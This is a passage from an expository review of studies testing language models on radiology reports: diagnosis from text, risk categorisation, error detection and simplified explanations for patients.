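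Five radiologists also made diagnoses from the same text without seeing the images. All five put the right tumour first less often when a general radiologist had written the report, by 5 to 18 points, so the problem was not unique to GPT-4. Either the text was less informative or the cases were harder, and the study can't separate these explanations because the two groups of reports described different patients. General radiologists wrote most of the reports at the second hospital, which had 10 of the 11 lymphomas. The gap for GPT-4 was 30 points at the first hospital and 8 at the second, where it could easily be due to chance. The Munich experiment is better evidence because every doctor described the same scans.

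Studies that compare models with radiologists can also mislead by giving only one side a description of the scan. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received images of 127 brain tumours with structured radiology reports, while the human readers received the images and basic details such as age. Claude listed the right tumour among three in 85% of cases and ChatGPT-4o in 83%, compared with 81% for qualified radiologists and 63% for trainees. The similar scores of the models and the qualified radiologists don't show equal skill at reading scans, because the models had the benefit of another radiologist's work. The radiologists also put the right tumour first in 69% of cases, compared with 50% for Claude and 45% for ChatGPT-4o, despite having less information.

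### Chest scans and a newer model

Song and colleagues ran a similar experiment on chest scans with Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model, and published it in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in May 2026. Five chest radiologists and five radiology residents diagnosed 93 complex cases. OC Academy's *Can AI Outperform Human Radiologists in Diagnostic Reasoning?* (2026) explains that the doctors described the key findings in their own words and that Gemini ranked five possible diagnoses without seeing the images. The researchers also tested Gemini on the images.

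Omnicuris, a medical education website, reports that Gemini was right in 52.7% of cases when given the images and 63.9% when given the readers' descriptions. It scored 67.3% with the radiologists' descriptions and 60.4% with the residents', so it did better with even the residents' descriptions than with the images. The gap of about 7 points between radiologists and residents is close to the 6 or 7 points between neuroradiologists and radiology residents in Munich, where the larger gap involved doctors with no radiology training.

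Gemini 3 Pro scored about 11 points higher with a written description than with images. The gap was much larger for GPT-4V, which scored 57% with a description and 4% with images. The two experiments used different scans and asked for different numbers of diagnoses, so the comparison is inexact. But the two models' image scores are so far apart that most of the change probably comes from better image reading.

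After seeing Gemini's output, the residents improved from 56.8% to 65.2%, while the radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly. The residents scored higher than the 60.4% Gemini achieved from their descriptions, so they must have used their own judgement as well as its answers. But models can hinder diagnosis as well as help it (AJR podcast page, 2026). In a later chest-imaging experiment, better-written explanations made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

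### Patient history and answer options

In *Diagnostic accuracy and consistency of ChatGPT-4o in radiology*, Atakır and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of two kinds of text that can accompany a scan without describing it: clinical information (what the patient's doctor knew) and multiple-choice options. They used 129 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the Radiological Society of North America, each with one image and five possible answers. They ran every combination on three ChatGPT accounts, and these are the average scores.

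| What ChatGPT-4o received | Without options | With five options |
|---|---|---|
| Neither image nor clinical information | not tested | 21% |
| Image | 20% | 61% |
| Clinical information | 45% | 75% |
| Image and clinical information | 53% | 81% |

The 21% in the first row is what random guessing would give, and the three accounts hardly agreed with one another. With the image alone, adding answer options raised ChatGPT-4o's score from 20% to 61%. The model must therefore have drawn some useful information from the image, but not enough to name the disease without the options. Patients have no answer options to choose from, so the 20% is the more relevant figure for that model.

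ChatGPT-4o reached the right diagnosis in 45% of cases from the clinical information without the scan or answer options. When the model already had the clinical information and answer options, adding the image raised its score by only 5 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

The low scores on the images are weak evidence against memorisation. The researchers argue that the cases were public, so a model that had memorised them should have scored higher. But a language model is more likely to have memorised a case's text than its picture, and memorisation would also produce the jump in accuracy when the text was added.

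Nine radiology residents, split into three groups of three, answered the same multiple-choice questions. A week later, they answered them again with access to ChatGPT-4o.

| What the residents received, besides options | ChatGPT-4o alone | Residents alone | Residents with ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 61% | 63% | 74% |
| Clinical information | 75% | 43% | 75% |
| Image and clinical information | 81% | 72% | 83% |

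Residents and ChatGPT-4o did about equally well with the image, but the residents did far worse with clinical information alone, an unfamiliar task for people who train by looking at scans. When they could use ChatGPT-4o, they nearly matched its score on clinical information alone, which may mean that they mostly adopted its answers. With both the image and ChatGPT-4o's help, they scored 13 points higher than the model did on its own, so the residents and the model seem to have corrected some of each other's mistakes. These differences are only suggestive, because each group had three residents and the questions were the same both times.

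### Descriptions made by software

Software can also describe the scan. In *Using Large Language Models to Translate Machine Results to Human Results*, Niraula and Stubblefield (2025) built a system that turns the output of a detection program into a chest X-ray report. They trained the program, YOLOv5, on more than 15,000 X-rays labeled for 14 kinds of abnormality. For each abnormality it detects in a new X-ray, the program outputs a label, a confidence score and the coordinates of a box around the abnormality. GPT-3.5 then writes the report's findings and impression from a text version of this output.

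Errors can enter along the way. In one example, the radiologist had reported a moderate pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) on the left, but GPT-3.5 reported an effusion in the "right middle lung field", getting both the side and the height wrong.

The side was wrong because the system mishandled the image's orientation. A chest X-ray normally shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so a box on the right of the picture should be reported as "left". The height was wrong because the system divided the picture into thirds and called the middle one the "middle lung field". Fluid normally collects at the bottom of the lung when a patient is upright, but a box around a moderate effusion can have its centre in the middle third. GPT-3.5 had no image to check, so it wrote a fluent report around the wrong location.

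It also left out two of the radiologist's findings: a curved spine and a faint density at the base of the right lung that suggested atelectasis (partial lung collapse). Worse, GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no associated lung collapse. The software had not reported a collapse, and GPT-3.5 treated that omission as a negative finding. A doctor reading the report would reasonably think that someone had looked for a collapse and found none.

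Despite such errors, the generated reports had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to the radiologists' reports. Cosine similarity represents each text as a list of numbers and compares the directions of the two lists, with 1 meaning the same direction. Chest X-ray reports share most of their vocabulary and subject matter, so two can score highly even if one has the fluid on the wrong side. The scores therefore don't show how many diagnoses were right. They were higher for obvious conditions, such as a large effusion or an enlarged heart, and lower for ambiguous or overlapping abnormalities.

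For a second version, Niraula and Stubblefield gave the marked image itself to GPT-4 with vision. Forty-seven people from nursing, engineering and computer science departments rated its reports 4.88 out of 5 for clarity. The clarity ratings don't measure accuracy, which a radiologist would have to judge.

Errors can carry over into measurements, where they are harder to notice. *BAAI Cardiac Agent* (2026) describes a heart MRI system that uses one tool to trace the outlines of the heart's chambers, then calculates how well the heart pumps. The system uses a specialised medical model, so we can't judge from its results how a general-purpose model would perform, but both would depend on accurate tracing. *CineMR* (2026) also combines a model that reads images and text with measuring tools for heart MRI.

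The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat. If the chamber holds 150 ml when full and 68 ml after contracting, the ejection fraction is (150 − 68) / 150, or 55%, which is normal. If the measuring software traces the contracted chamber slightly too large and gets 80 ml, the result is 47%, which doctors would usually call mildly reduced. A language model that receives only "ejection fraction 47%" can explain the number correctly and still mislead the patient about their heart.

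A table of measurements also limits what a report can mention. In *Automated generation of echocardiography reports using artificial intelligence*, researchers gave ChatGPT only heart ultrasound measurements and clinical information, and asked for a report, a diagnosis and advice on next steps. If such a table has no row for fluid around the heart, the model cannot determine whether there is any.

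A radiologist's report, unlike software measurements, can include whatever the radiologist thinks important. In *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 analysis of cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports*, GPT-4 used heart MRI reports from 396 patients, without the radiologist's conclusion, to decide whether each patient had myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle). It also had blood results and other clinical details. Its accuracy was 83%, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 78%. A resident with one year's experience of heart MRI had a similar accuracy of 86%, and more experienced readers did better. No study here tested the same model on both a radiologist's report and software measurements of the same heart, so the size of the difference in performance is unknown.

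Information can also be lost when a language model extracts it from a written report. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) tested whether LLaMA 3.1, a model with downloadable weights, could extract facts from 947 reports from a Dutch-language memory clinic. The model scored 87 to 96% on standard ratings of brain shrinkage and white-matter damage, but gave the right number of infarcts (areas of dead tissue from a blocked vessel) in only 66% of reports. Showing it well-chosen examples raised this to 81%. If these counts were passed to a second language model, it would receive the wrong number in many cases, even though the original report was right.

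### What an omission costs

Suppose that 100 patients each have one subtle finding, in the sense of a faint one, and that the describer notes it in 60 of them. The language model interprets 80% of the noted findings correctly, which makes 48 patients. For the other 40, the finding isn't in the text, so the model cannot interpret it. If it never recovers an omission, overall accuracy can be at most 48%, even though the model is right 80% of the time when it has the finding. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any describer, human or software:

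overall accuracy = (share noted × accuracy on noted findings) + (share omitted × share of omissions recovered)

| Findings noted | Model right on noted findings | Omissions recovered | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0% | 48% |
| 60% | 95% | 0% | 57% |
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 72% |
| 60% | 80% | 25% | 58% |

With these numbers, a better describer helps more than a much better language model. Even a perfect language model could not get above 60% unless it inferred some of what the describer left out.

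More sensitive detection software would note a larger share of findings but also produce more false alarms. A text-only model would then have to separate real findings from false alarms without seeing the scan. Inaccurate case descriptions by users are also a problem, according to *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI* (2025).

The patient's history can sometimes make up for an omission. If a tall young man has sudden chest pain and his report omits a pneumothorax, a model may still suggest one and recommend that a radiologist recheck the scan. ChatGPT-4o's score of 45% from clinical information alone shows that this can work surprisingly often in published cases, though the case authors may have chosen histories that point towards the answer. The model is still only inferring that the finding exists, and it can't determine its size or side. Recovery is probably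 harder if the report states "no pneumothorax", because that is evidence against the right answer.

A patient's history is least useful for incidental findings, which are unrelated to the reason for the scan. If a radiologist overlooks a small nodule at the base of the lung on a CT scan for a kidney stone, the patient's back pain gives the model no reason to suspect the nodule.

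## Tests on labelled reports: urgency, risk categories and planted errors

Researchers can test language models on finished reports for which the right answer is known, either because experts labelled the reports or because the researchers planted errors in them. Like any text-only test, this doesn't show whether the radiologist read the scan correctly.

### Urgent findings

Some findings are critical, meaning the radiologist should alert the patient's doctor at once. Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a study in which Talati and colleagues at Stanford tested whether GPT-4 could identify such findings in written reports.

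A report can mention a dangerous condition without describing a new emergency, so the researchers sorted critical findings into three groups. A new pneumothorax, for example, would be a true critical finding. One that doctors are already treating with a chest drain would be known or expected, and "possible pneumothorax versus skin fold" would be equivocal.

The researchers gave GPT-4 five labelled examples with its instructions. They tested it on 123 reports of various scans from a public hospital database and on 180 chest X-ray reports from another collection. They reported precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), and recall, also called sensitivity.

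| Type of finding | Various scans: PPV | Various scans: sensitivity | Chest X-rays: PPV | Chest X-rays: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True critical | 90.1% | 86.9% | 82.6% | 98.3% |
| Known or expected | 80.9% | 85.0% | 76.9% | 71.4% |
| Equivocal | 80.5% | 94.3% | 70.8% | 85.0% |

GPT-4's positive predictive value was 10 to 12 points lower for equivocal findings than for true critical ones. Its sensitivity was lower for equivocal findings on the chest X-rays but higher on the other set, so it didn't consistently miss them. Its more consistent error was calling findings equivocal when the experts did not. The chest X-ray set had only 20 equivocal findings and 14 known ones, so a single finding could change its sensitivity for either category by 5 to 7 points.

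Mistral-7B, a small model that the researchers ran on their own computers, did much worse on the ambiguous cases. On the various scans, its positive predictive value was 76% for true critical findings, 41% for equivocal ones and 34% for known ones.

In ordinary use, a larger share of both models' alarms would probably be false. The researchers found the first set of reports by searching for terms associated with critical findings, so urgent problems were much more common in that set than in a hospital's normal workload.

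### Risk categories

Radiologists summarise some findings with a risk category. BI-RADS, the system for breast imaging, has seven main categories. *MammoWise* (2026), a system that drafts mammogram reports, lists them in its instructions to language models.

| BI-RADS category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete; the patient needs more imaging |
| 1 | Negative |
| 2 | Benign |
| 3 | Probably benign; short-term follow-up |
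| 4 | Suspicious; biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer |
| 6 | Cancer already confirmed by biopsy |

An error of one category can change a patient's care, because category 3 usually leads to another scan in a few months and category 4 to a biopsy. Similar systems exist for the liver, lungs, prostate and other organs.

Early chatbots were poor at assigning these categories. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Reporting and Data Systems Categorization*, published in 2024, the best of three chatbots, Claude-2, averaged 57% on 30 reports, even with examples and the official guidelines.

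Bose, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-RADS Synthetic Radiology Report Dataset and Head-to-Head Benchmarking*, tested GPT-5.2 and 41 configurations of smaller models with downloadable weights on 1,600 reports covering ten systems for assigning risk categories. Radiologists first rated each system's complexity from 3 to 10, based on its number of categories, the steps needed to assign one and how much the system relies on judgement. The lung cancer screening system scored 4 because it relies mostly on size thresholds in millimetres.

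The system for liver CT and MRI scored 10. To use it, a radiologist judges features such as "washout", in which a lesion loses contrast dye faster than the surrounding liver. They then look up the combination of features in a table and adjust the result for secondary signs.

| Complexity of the system | Smaller models, average accuracy | GPT-5.2 accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 73.5% | 91.0% | 17.5 points |
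| 5 to 8 | 62.1% | 76.9% | 14.8 points |
| Above 8 | 49.4% | 90.0% | 40.6 points |

The gap between GPT-5.2 and the smaller models was by far the largest for the most complex systems, but it didn't grow steadily with complexity. On two systems of middling complexity, for ovarian MRI and for neck scans after cancer treatment, the smaller models scored about the same on average as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did worst on the middling systems, so radiologists' judgement of complexity predicted difficulty well for the smaller models but not for GPT-5.2.

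Language models wrote all 1,600 reports, and radiologists checked and corrected them. GPT-5.2 was one of these models, which may have given it an advantage. The instructions for writing the reports also allowed the impression to include the category, so in some cases a model may have only had to copy it.

### Separating the reading from the rules

*Improving O-RADS Risk Stratification from Ultrasound Reports* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used real reports and more recent models. O-RADS is the equivalent of BI-RADS for masses in or near the ovary. The researchers removed the original categories from Chinese reports on 390 masses and asked eight models to categorise each one. Two experts set the correct categories from the same text, and a third settled their disagreements.

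The models worked in three ways. In the first, they relied on what they had learned about O-RADS in training, plus two examples. In the second, they also received the full rules. In the third, they only extracted features from the report, such as "solid" or "irregular wall", and an ordinary computer program applied the rules.

| Method | Accuracy of the eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 65.6–92.8% | GPT-5.5 |
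| Rules supplied to the model | 82.6–95.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Model extracts features, program applies rules | 95.6–99.2% | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

Under the O-RADS rules, for example, a smooth-walled cyst with several compartments belongs in category 3 if it is under 10 cm across and has no more than moderate blood flow. An irregular inner wall moves the same cyst to category 4. The program always applies such a rule the same way, whereas a language model may overlook a criterion or give it too little weight.

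Most models working from their own knowledge did worst on category 3, which covers masses with a low risk of cancer. Their accuracy in this category ranged from 34 to 87%, compared with 92 to 100% when the program applied the rules.

Claude Fable 5 had the lowest overall score with every method, but it improved from 66% to 96% when it only had to extract features. Most of its errors therefore probably came from applying the rules rather than misreading the reports. Part of the improvement may be due to better instructions, which the researchers had refined for the extraction task on a few separate reports.

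Gemini 3.6 Flash made only three errors with the third method, but one was serious. The model missed fluid in the abdomen, which can be a sign that cancer has spread, and put the mass in category 3 instead of category 5.

The categories in the original reports matched the experts' answers for only 87.7% of the masses, usually because the radiologists had chosen too high a category. But those radiologists had seen the images and may have responded to something they didn't write down. The experts saw only the text, and the study excluded reports that lacked key features, so the result doesn't show that the models are better than radiologists at judging ovarian masses.

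### Measurements and thresholds

Language models used to be known for bad arithmetic, which would be a serious weakness in a field full of measurements. *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* (Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on six tasks, with 300 reports per task. In three tasks, the model had to give a number, such as the size of the largest lung nodule. In the other three, it had to apply a threshold given in the prompt.

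One threshold was for the width of the common bile duct, which carries bile to the intestine. The prompt set the upper limit of normal at 6 mm up to the age of 60, plus 0.1 mm for each year after that. The limit for a 75-year-old is 6 + (15 × 0.1) = 7.5 mm, so a 7 mm duct is normal at 75 but dilated at 50. The model had to find the patient's age, pick out the current width of the common bile duct, calculate the limit and compare the width with it.

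GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, scored at least 99% on all six tasks. The older o1-mini scored between 92% and 100%. Neither made an obvious mathematical mistake, but there were errors about what a number referred to, such as mistaking an image's series number for a measurement or confusing the common bile duct with another duct.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, was much less reliable. It did worst on positron emission tomography (PET), which shows how strongly tissues take up a radioactive tracer. It had to identify reports of any area with an uptake value above 5, excluding two areas where high uptake is normal. Llama detected 97% of these reports but wrongly flagged two thirds of the others. In 75 of its answers, it supplied an uptake value that wasn't in the report.

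Llama's accuracy at finding the lowest bone-density score also depended on the form of the answer, falling from 99% to 37% when the researchers asked for the number alone. Part of this drop came from stricter marking, which counted any answer with extra words as wrong, but GPT-5-mini stayed at 99% under the same rules.

The tasks did not include calculating growth between scans, which is often what a patient with a lung nodule most needs to know.

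### Planted errors

A model that can find and compare numbers may still miss a statement that makes no medical sense. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, using 256 reports from a German-speaking hospital (104 on CT scans, 104 on MRI scans and 48 on X-rays). They translated the reports into English and made four altered versions of each, every version with one error of a different type, which gave 1,024 altered reports.

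| Type of error | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A 12 mm lesion in the right frontal lobe of the brain | The same lesion in the left frontal lobe |
| Physiologically impossible finding | "Calcifications" in three parts of the brain | "Metal calcifications" in the same places |
| Inconsistent diagnosis | Lung cancer stable under treatment | Lung cancer progressing, although the findings show no change |
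| Inappropriate recommendation | Nothing acute, no follow-up needed | Nothing acute, but an urgent CT scan of the lung arteries |

A radiologist and a radiology resident wrote the errors. Two other radiologists confirmed that each was a plausible mistake that could affect a patient's care.

The researchers gave every altered report to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and to Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had to determine whether the report contained an error and, if so, which of the four types it was. The table shows how often each model flagged a report as containing an error.

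| Type of error | GPT-4.1, CT | GPT-4.1, MRI | GPT-4.1, X-ray | GPT-4.1, all | Llama 3.3, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | 82% | 49% | 79% | 68% | 52% |
| Impossible finding | 46% | 34% | 48% | 41% | 31% |
| Inconsistent diagnosis | 88% | 71% | 75% | 79% | 67% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | 72% | 80% | 85% | 78% | 66% |

Both models were worst at detecting impossible findings, on every type of scan. GPT-4.1 flagged 72 to 85% of the reports with inappropriate recommendations but only 34 to 48% of those with impossible findings.

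GPT-4.1 also missed half of the wrong locations in MRI reports. Such an error could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. The researchers suggest that the model did better on CT reports because these use more standardised wording.

GPT-4.1 often named the wrong type of error even when it flagged a report. Among the reports it flagged, it named the right type for 90% of inappropriate recommendations but only 30% of impossible findings, little better than choosing one of the four types at random. Some of the wrong answers may have been reasonable, since an impossible finding can also look like an inconsistency. In other cases, GPT-4.1 may have flagged something else in the report and missed the planted error. It flagged the report and named the right type for only 32 of all 256 impossible findings (12.5%).

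### Why impossible findings were hard to spot

Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues distinguish pattern-based errors from reasoning-dependent ones. An urgent scan after a normal result is a pattern-based error, because it departs from the usual pattern of reports. An impossible finding is a reasoning-dependent error, because recognising it requires medical knowledge. The researchers argue that language models learn which words tend to follow one another, and so cannot determine whether a plausible-sounding sentence is medically possible.

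This explanation only partly fits the examples. A model can detect the inappropriate recommendation by comparing two neighbouring sentences that contradict each other, but nothing else in the report contradicts "metal calcifications". The error there is one extra word, "metal", in a list of harmless findings. To detect it, a model has to apply the fact that calcifications are deposits of calcium salts and, more importantly, identify the phrase as one that needs checking.

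The phrase "metal calcifications" may also be a poor test of whether a model understands physiology. Calcium is chemically a metal, so the phrase is odd but not plainly false to someone outside radiology. In a translated report, it could pass for a clumsy translation.

Models can catch some impossible statements. *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on errors that a Beijing hospital had logged during routine work. The models were best at detecting numerical errors, which included measurements given in metres instead of millimetres. A lesion 12 metres wide is as impossible as a metal calcification, but the unit makes the error much easier to see.

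Because the two models had similar results, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues also suggested that current language models have a fundamental limitation. That conclusion is too broad for a test of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, neither of which reasons at length before answering. In Bose and colleagues' test of risk categories, the smaller models averaged 68% with such reasoning switched on and 57% without it. The two averages covered partly different models, and the task was different, but the result suggests that models that reason should also be tested on the impossible findings.

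### How far to trust the detection rates

Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues point out several limits of their test, including that they ran each model only once and used a simple prompt. Random variation is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 78% against 41%. The prompt matters more because better instructions might have raised the scores considerably, though it resembles what many users would type.

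*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a 2026 study of Chinese reports, found that DeepSeek-R1 detected 61% of errors with instructions alone and 84% after seeing a few examples. Nobody has shown that examples would help as much with impossible findings, which may have little in common with one another.

All the reports in the count contained an error, so the test can't measure false alarms. A model that answered "error" every time would have scored 100%. GPT-4.1 didn't do this, since it found no error in two thirds of the MRI reports with impossible findings. But it may have answered "error" for some reports without detecting the actual error, and those answers would still have counted as correct.

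A model's confidence rating may not help users recognise false alarms. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), researchers had models compare a report's conclusion with its findings and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Most of the ratings were 5.

The study also had no human comparison, although the researchers say that any radiologist would immediately recognise an error like "metal calcifications". Radiologists who know a phrase is wrong may overestimate how easily they would notice it in a long report. In the Chinese emergency study, two groups of radiology residents detected only 52% and 53% of planted errors, while more senior radiologists detected 69% to 94%.

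Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues also say that, in an earlier study by Gertz and colleagues, radiologists detected 82.7% of errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review by Yi, Chen and colleagues, attributes that score to GPT-4 and reports 89.3% for senior radiologists.

GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 are now old, so their published scores don't show whether current models would still miss the impossible findings. The altered reports are public, and others can use them to repeat the test.

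### Numerical and interpretive errors

In an earlier test, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues planted 397 errors of five types in 100 reports and left another 20 unchanged (*Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, 2025). In June 2024 they described the error types to four models and asked them to list every error. GPT-4o found 88% of the errors, GPT-4 83%, Llama 3 79% and Mixtral 73%.

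GPT-4o's score is much higher than GPT-4.1's overall detection rate of 67% in the later test, but the tests differed too much to show that the older model was better. The errors Salam and colleagues planted included misspellings and wrong units, and their prompt gave more guidance. The models did about equally well on the type of error that both tests included. GPT-4o found 76% of the discrepancies between findings and impression, and GPT-4.1 flagged 79% of the reports with inconsistent diagnoses.

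Li and colleagues used the same five types for their 1,170 logged errors. Their scores, out of 1, combine sensitivity and positive predictive value.

| Type of error | Salam and colleagues: share detected, four models | Li and colleagues: score with a plain prompt, seven models | Li and colleagues: score with a six-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 88% | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Omission or insertion | 83% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
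| Typographical | 75% | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Findings and impression disagree | 73% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Interpretation | 70% | 0.57 | 0.75 |

In both studies, numerical errors were the easiest to detect and interpretation errors the hardest. A wrong number often conflicts with another number in the report or has an implausible unit, whereas an interpretation error may not conflict with anything else in the report. Li and colleagues give the example of a report that describes a large mass in the lung but recommends only observation. Detecting this error requires knowing that such a mass normally calls for prompt action.

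This example also shows that pattern-based and reasoning-dependent errors aren't sharply distinct. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues would probably class the error as an inappropriate recommendation, which was one of the easier types in their test. But a recommendation to do too little may be harder to detect than one for an urgent scan after a normal result, because many other reports sensibly recommend "observation".

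Omissions and insertions were much easier to detect in Salam and colleagues' test than in Li and colleagues'. Salam and colleagues added or removed words in the impression, which a model can compare with the findings section. Li and colleagues also counted critical findings that were missing from the report, and the text may contain no sign of these.

When Salam and colleagues had four models check 20 unchanged reports, the models raised one false alarm in 80 checks: Llama 3 flagged a correctly named vertebra as an error. The researchers didn't count suggestions for clearer wording as false alarms. The altered reports contained two to seven errors each, far more than normal, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would proofread at the error rates found in daily work.

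Li and colleagues gave the models a six-step checklist, telling them to check anatomy, measurements, consistency between sections, agreement between findings and impression, completeness and terminology, in that order. The checklist helped most with omissions and interpretation errors, the two error types with the lowest scores under the plain prompt. Some of the gain came from working step by step. GPT-4o's overall score was 0.88 with the plain prompt, 0.90 when the researchers told it to reason in steps and 0.93 with the checklist.

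All seven models were from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may need less guidance. Even with the checklist, they missed about a quarter of the complex interpretation errors. Catching most of the errors they still missed required knowledge of diagnostic criteria that weren't in the report.

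## Studies of report explanations for patients

Unlike proofreading, explaining a report to a patient requires a model to replace the radiologist's wording, which can introduce errors. Many patients ask for an explanation because they can't follow the original report, so they will often miss these errors.

### Reading the report before the doctor does

The estimate that patients see nearly half of radiology reports before the ordering doctor comes from outpatients at three campuses of one private US health system. In January 2022, the system stopped holding results back for 36 hours and began releasing them to patients immediately to comply with the federal 21st Century Cures Act, as Imaging Technology News explains. The share of reports that patients opened before the ordering doctor did then rose from 18.5% to 44.0%, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Patients under 60 took a median of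 1.8 hours to open a report.

Most patients seem to want their results immediately, even before talking to a doctor. In a survey of more than 8,100 patients at four academic medical centres, nearly 96% preferred this, according to Radiology Business' *Patients overwhelmingly want early access to their imaging results, new survey finds*.

Some patients and caregivers ask chatbots about imaging results. In *Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey*, a woman describes using ChatGPT to understand her husband's MRI report before he saw a specialist. Morris Panner, the president of the imaging company Intelerad, gave a model the results of his own scan and got the answer that he looked fine in general but might want to ask a doctor a question or two. Imaging Technology News, which tells his story, also reports that 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and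 wellness every week, though that figure isn't limited to imaging.

### Ratings by patients and clinicians

Most studies of report explanations have asked people to rate the explanations. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 such studies, published between 2022 and 2025. In total, 387 patients and members of the public and 121 clinicians assessed 12,922 simplified reports. Thirty-five of the studies used OpenAI's GPT models. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

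| Who rated | What they rated | Average | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | How understandable the original was | 2.16 | 11 |
| Patients and public | How understandable the simplified version was | 4.04 | 14 |
| Clinicians | Completeness | 4.53 | 14 |
| Clinicians | Accuracy | 4.45 | 27 |
| Clinicians | Suitability for release to patients | 3.93 | 3 |
| Clinicians | Absence of potential harm | 3.79 | 6 |

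Clinicians were more cautious about releasing the simplified reports than their accuracy ratings might suggest, but few studies examined release or harm. Accuracy ratings averaged 4.09 for GPT-3.5 and 4.77 for GPT-4.

The simplified reports also scored well on readability formulas. The average CT report went from university level to a level suitable for children aged 11 to 13. These formulas mostly count words, sentences and syllables, so they don't measure whether a report is accurate.

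Thirteen studies counted errors of any kind, and the pooled rate was 7.2%. The raw rate was lower, at 4.5% (353 of 7,774 reports), because pooling gives small studies more weight than their size alone would. The rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, but it was based on only two studies.

None of the 38 studies observed patients using a model on their own reports. Researchers chose the model and wrote the prompt, so the results may not apply to a patient who pastes a report into a free chatbot.

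Patients' preferences are also weak evidence of accuracy. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4 simplify ten Italian breast imaging reports to 50 words each in February 2024. The 314 patients, who didn't know who had written which version, preferred ChatGPT's in 63% of 2,965 comparisons. Their preference was about equally strong for normal reports and for those that strongly suggested cancer.

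Twenty physicians rated the same texts correct or highly correct in 72% of evaluations and potentially misleading in 10.5%. They found no major errors, such as leaving out the side (left or right) or giving the wrong BI-RADS category. Although they usually preferred the radiologist's version for themselves, they considered ChatGPT's better for patients in 81% of evaluations.

### Feeling informed and being informed

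A trial in Munich found that simplifying CT reports had a large effect on how well patients felt they understood them. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), Philipp Prucker and colleagues enrolled 200 adults with cancer who had a routine CT scan in April or May 2025. They alternately assigned patients to receive a standard report or a version simplified with Llama 3.3 70B, which a radiologist had to review.

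Yee reports in *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports* that patients took a median of 2 minutes to read the simplified reports and 7 minutes to read the standard ones. With the simplified version, the odds of a better rating were about 13 times as high for comprehension and about 21 times as high for clarity. But the patients rated their own comprehension, and the trial did not hide which version they had.

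Radiologists also checked the 100 simplified reports and found factual errors in 6, omissions in 7 and inappropriate additions in 3. Four of the factual errors and four of the omissions were severe, so between 4 and 8 reports had a severe error, depending on how many had both. This is several times the 0.9% in the review, although the studies may have defined a serious error differently. Patients may find a simplified report clear even if it leaves out a new tumour.

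A study at Emory University in Atlanta also relied on self-ratings. In summer 2025, 100 patients used a web application with GPT-5 summaries of their reports, clickable definitions and short videos. Their median rating of their own comprehension rose from 4 to 5 out of 5, according to the radiology website RT Medical. The study had no control group, and its design can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the videos and definitions.

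Radiologists had edited the Emory summaries first, removing an average of about 25 words from each and adding almost none. Only 26% of the patients said they would be "very comfortable" with summaries that a doctor had not edited.

Two studies of online volunteers reached different conclusions about anxiety. In one, from the University of California, San Francisco, 1,815 people read three lung cancer screening reports and ChatGPT's simplified versions, which a radiologist had checked. They reported better comprehension and less anxiety after reading the simplified versions, according to RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*. But everyone read the original first, so some of the improvement may come from reading about the same result twice.

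Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, avoided this problem by randomly giving each of 803 people only one version of a brain MRI report. They also tested comprehension with a quiz. People averaged 5.78 out of 7 with the simplified version and 5.61 with the original, a small but statistically significant difference. Anxiety was nearly the same in both groups.

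About 82% of the participants had a university degree, and those who read the original text already scored 80% on the quiz, which left little room for simplification to raise scores. The small gain therefore doesn't show that simplification is useless. Patients with less education might benefit more, or might still struggle with the simplified text.

*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026), the largest study with real patients, compared three models on 320 reports and then tested simplified reports with 800 patients. The simplified reports improved both self-rated and objectively measured comprehension, and they reduced anxiety. Patients with more education still understood more. The models' output was inconsistent and sometimes left out anatomical details.

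### Twelve thousand answers to patients' questions

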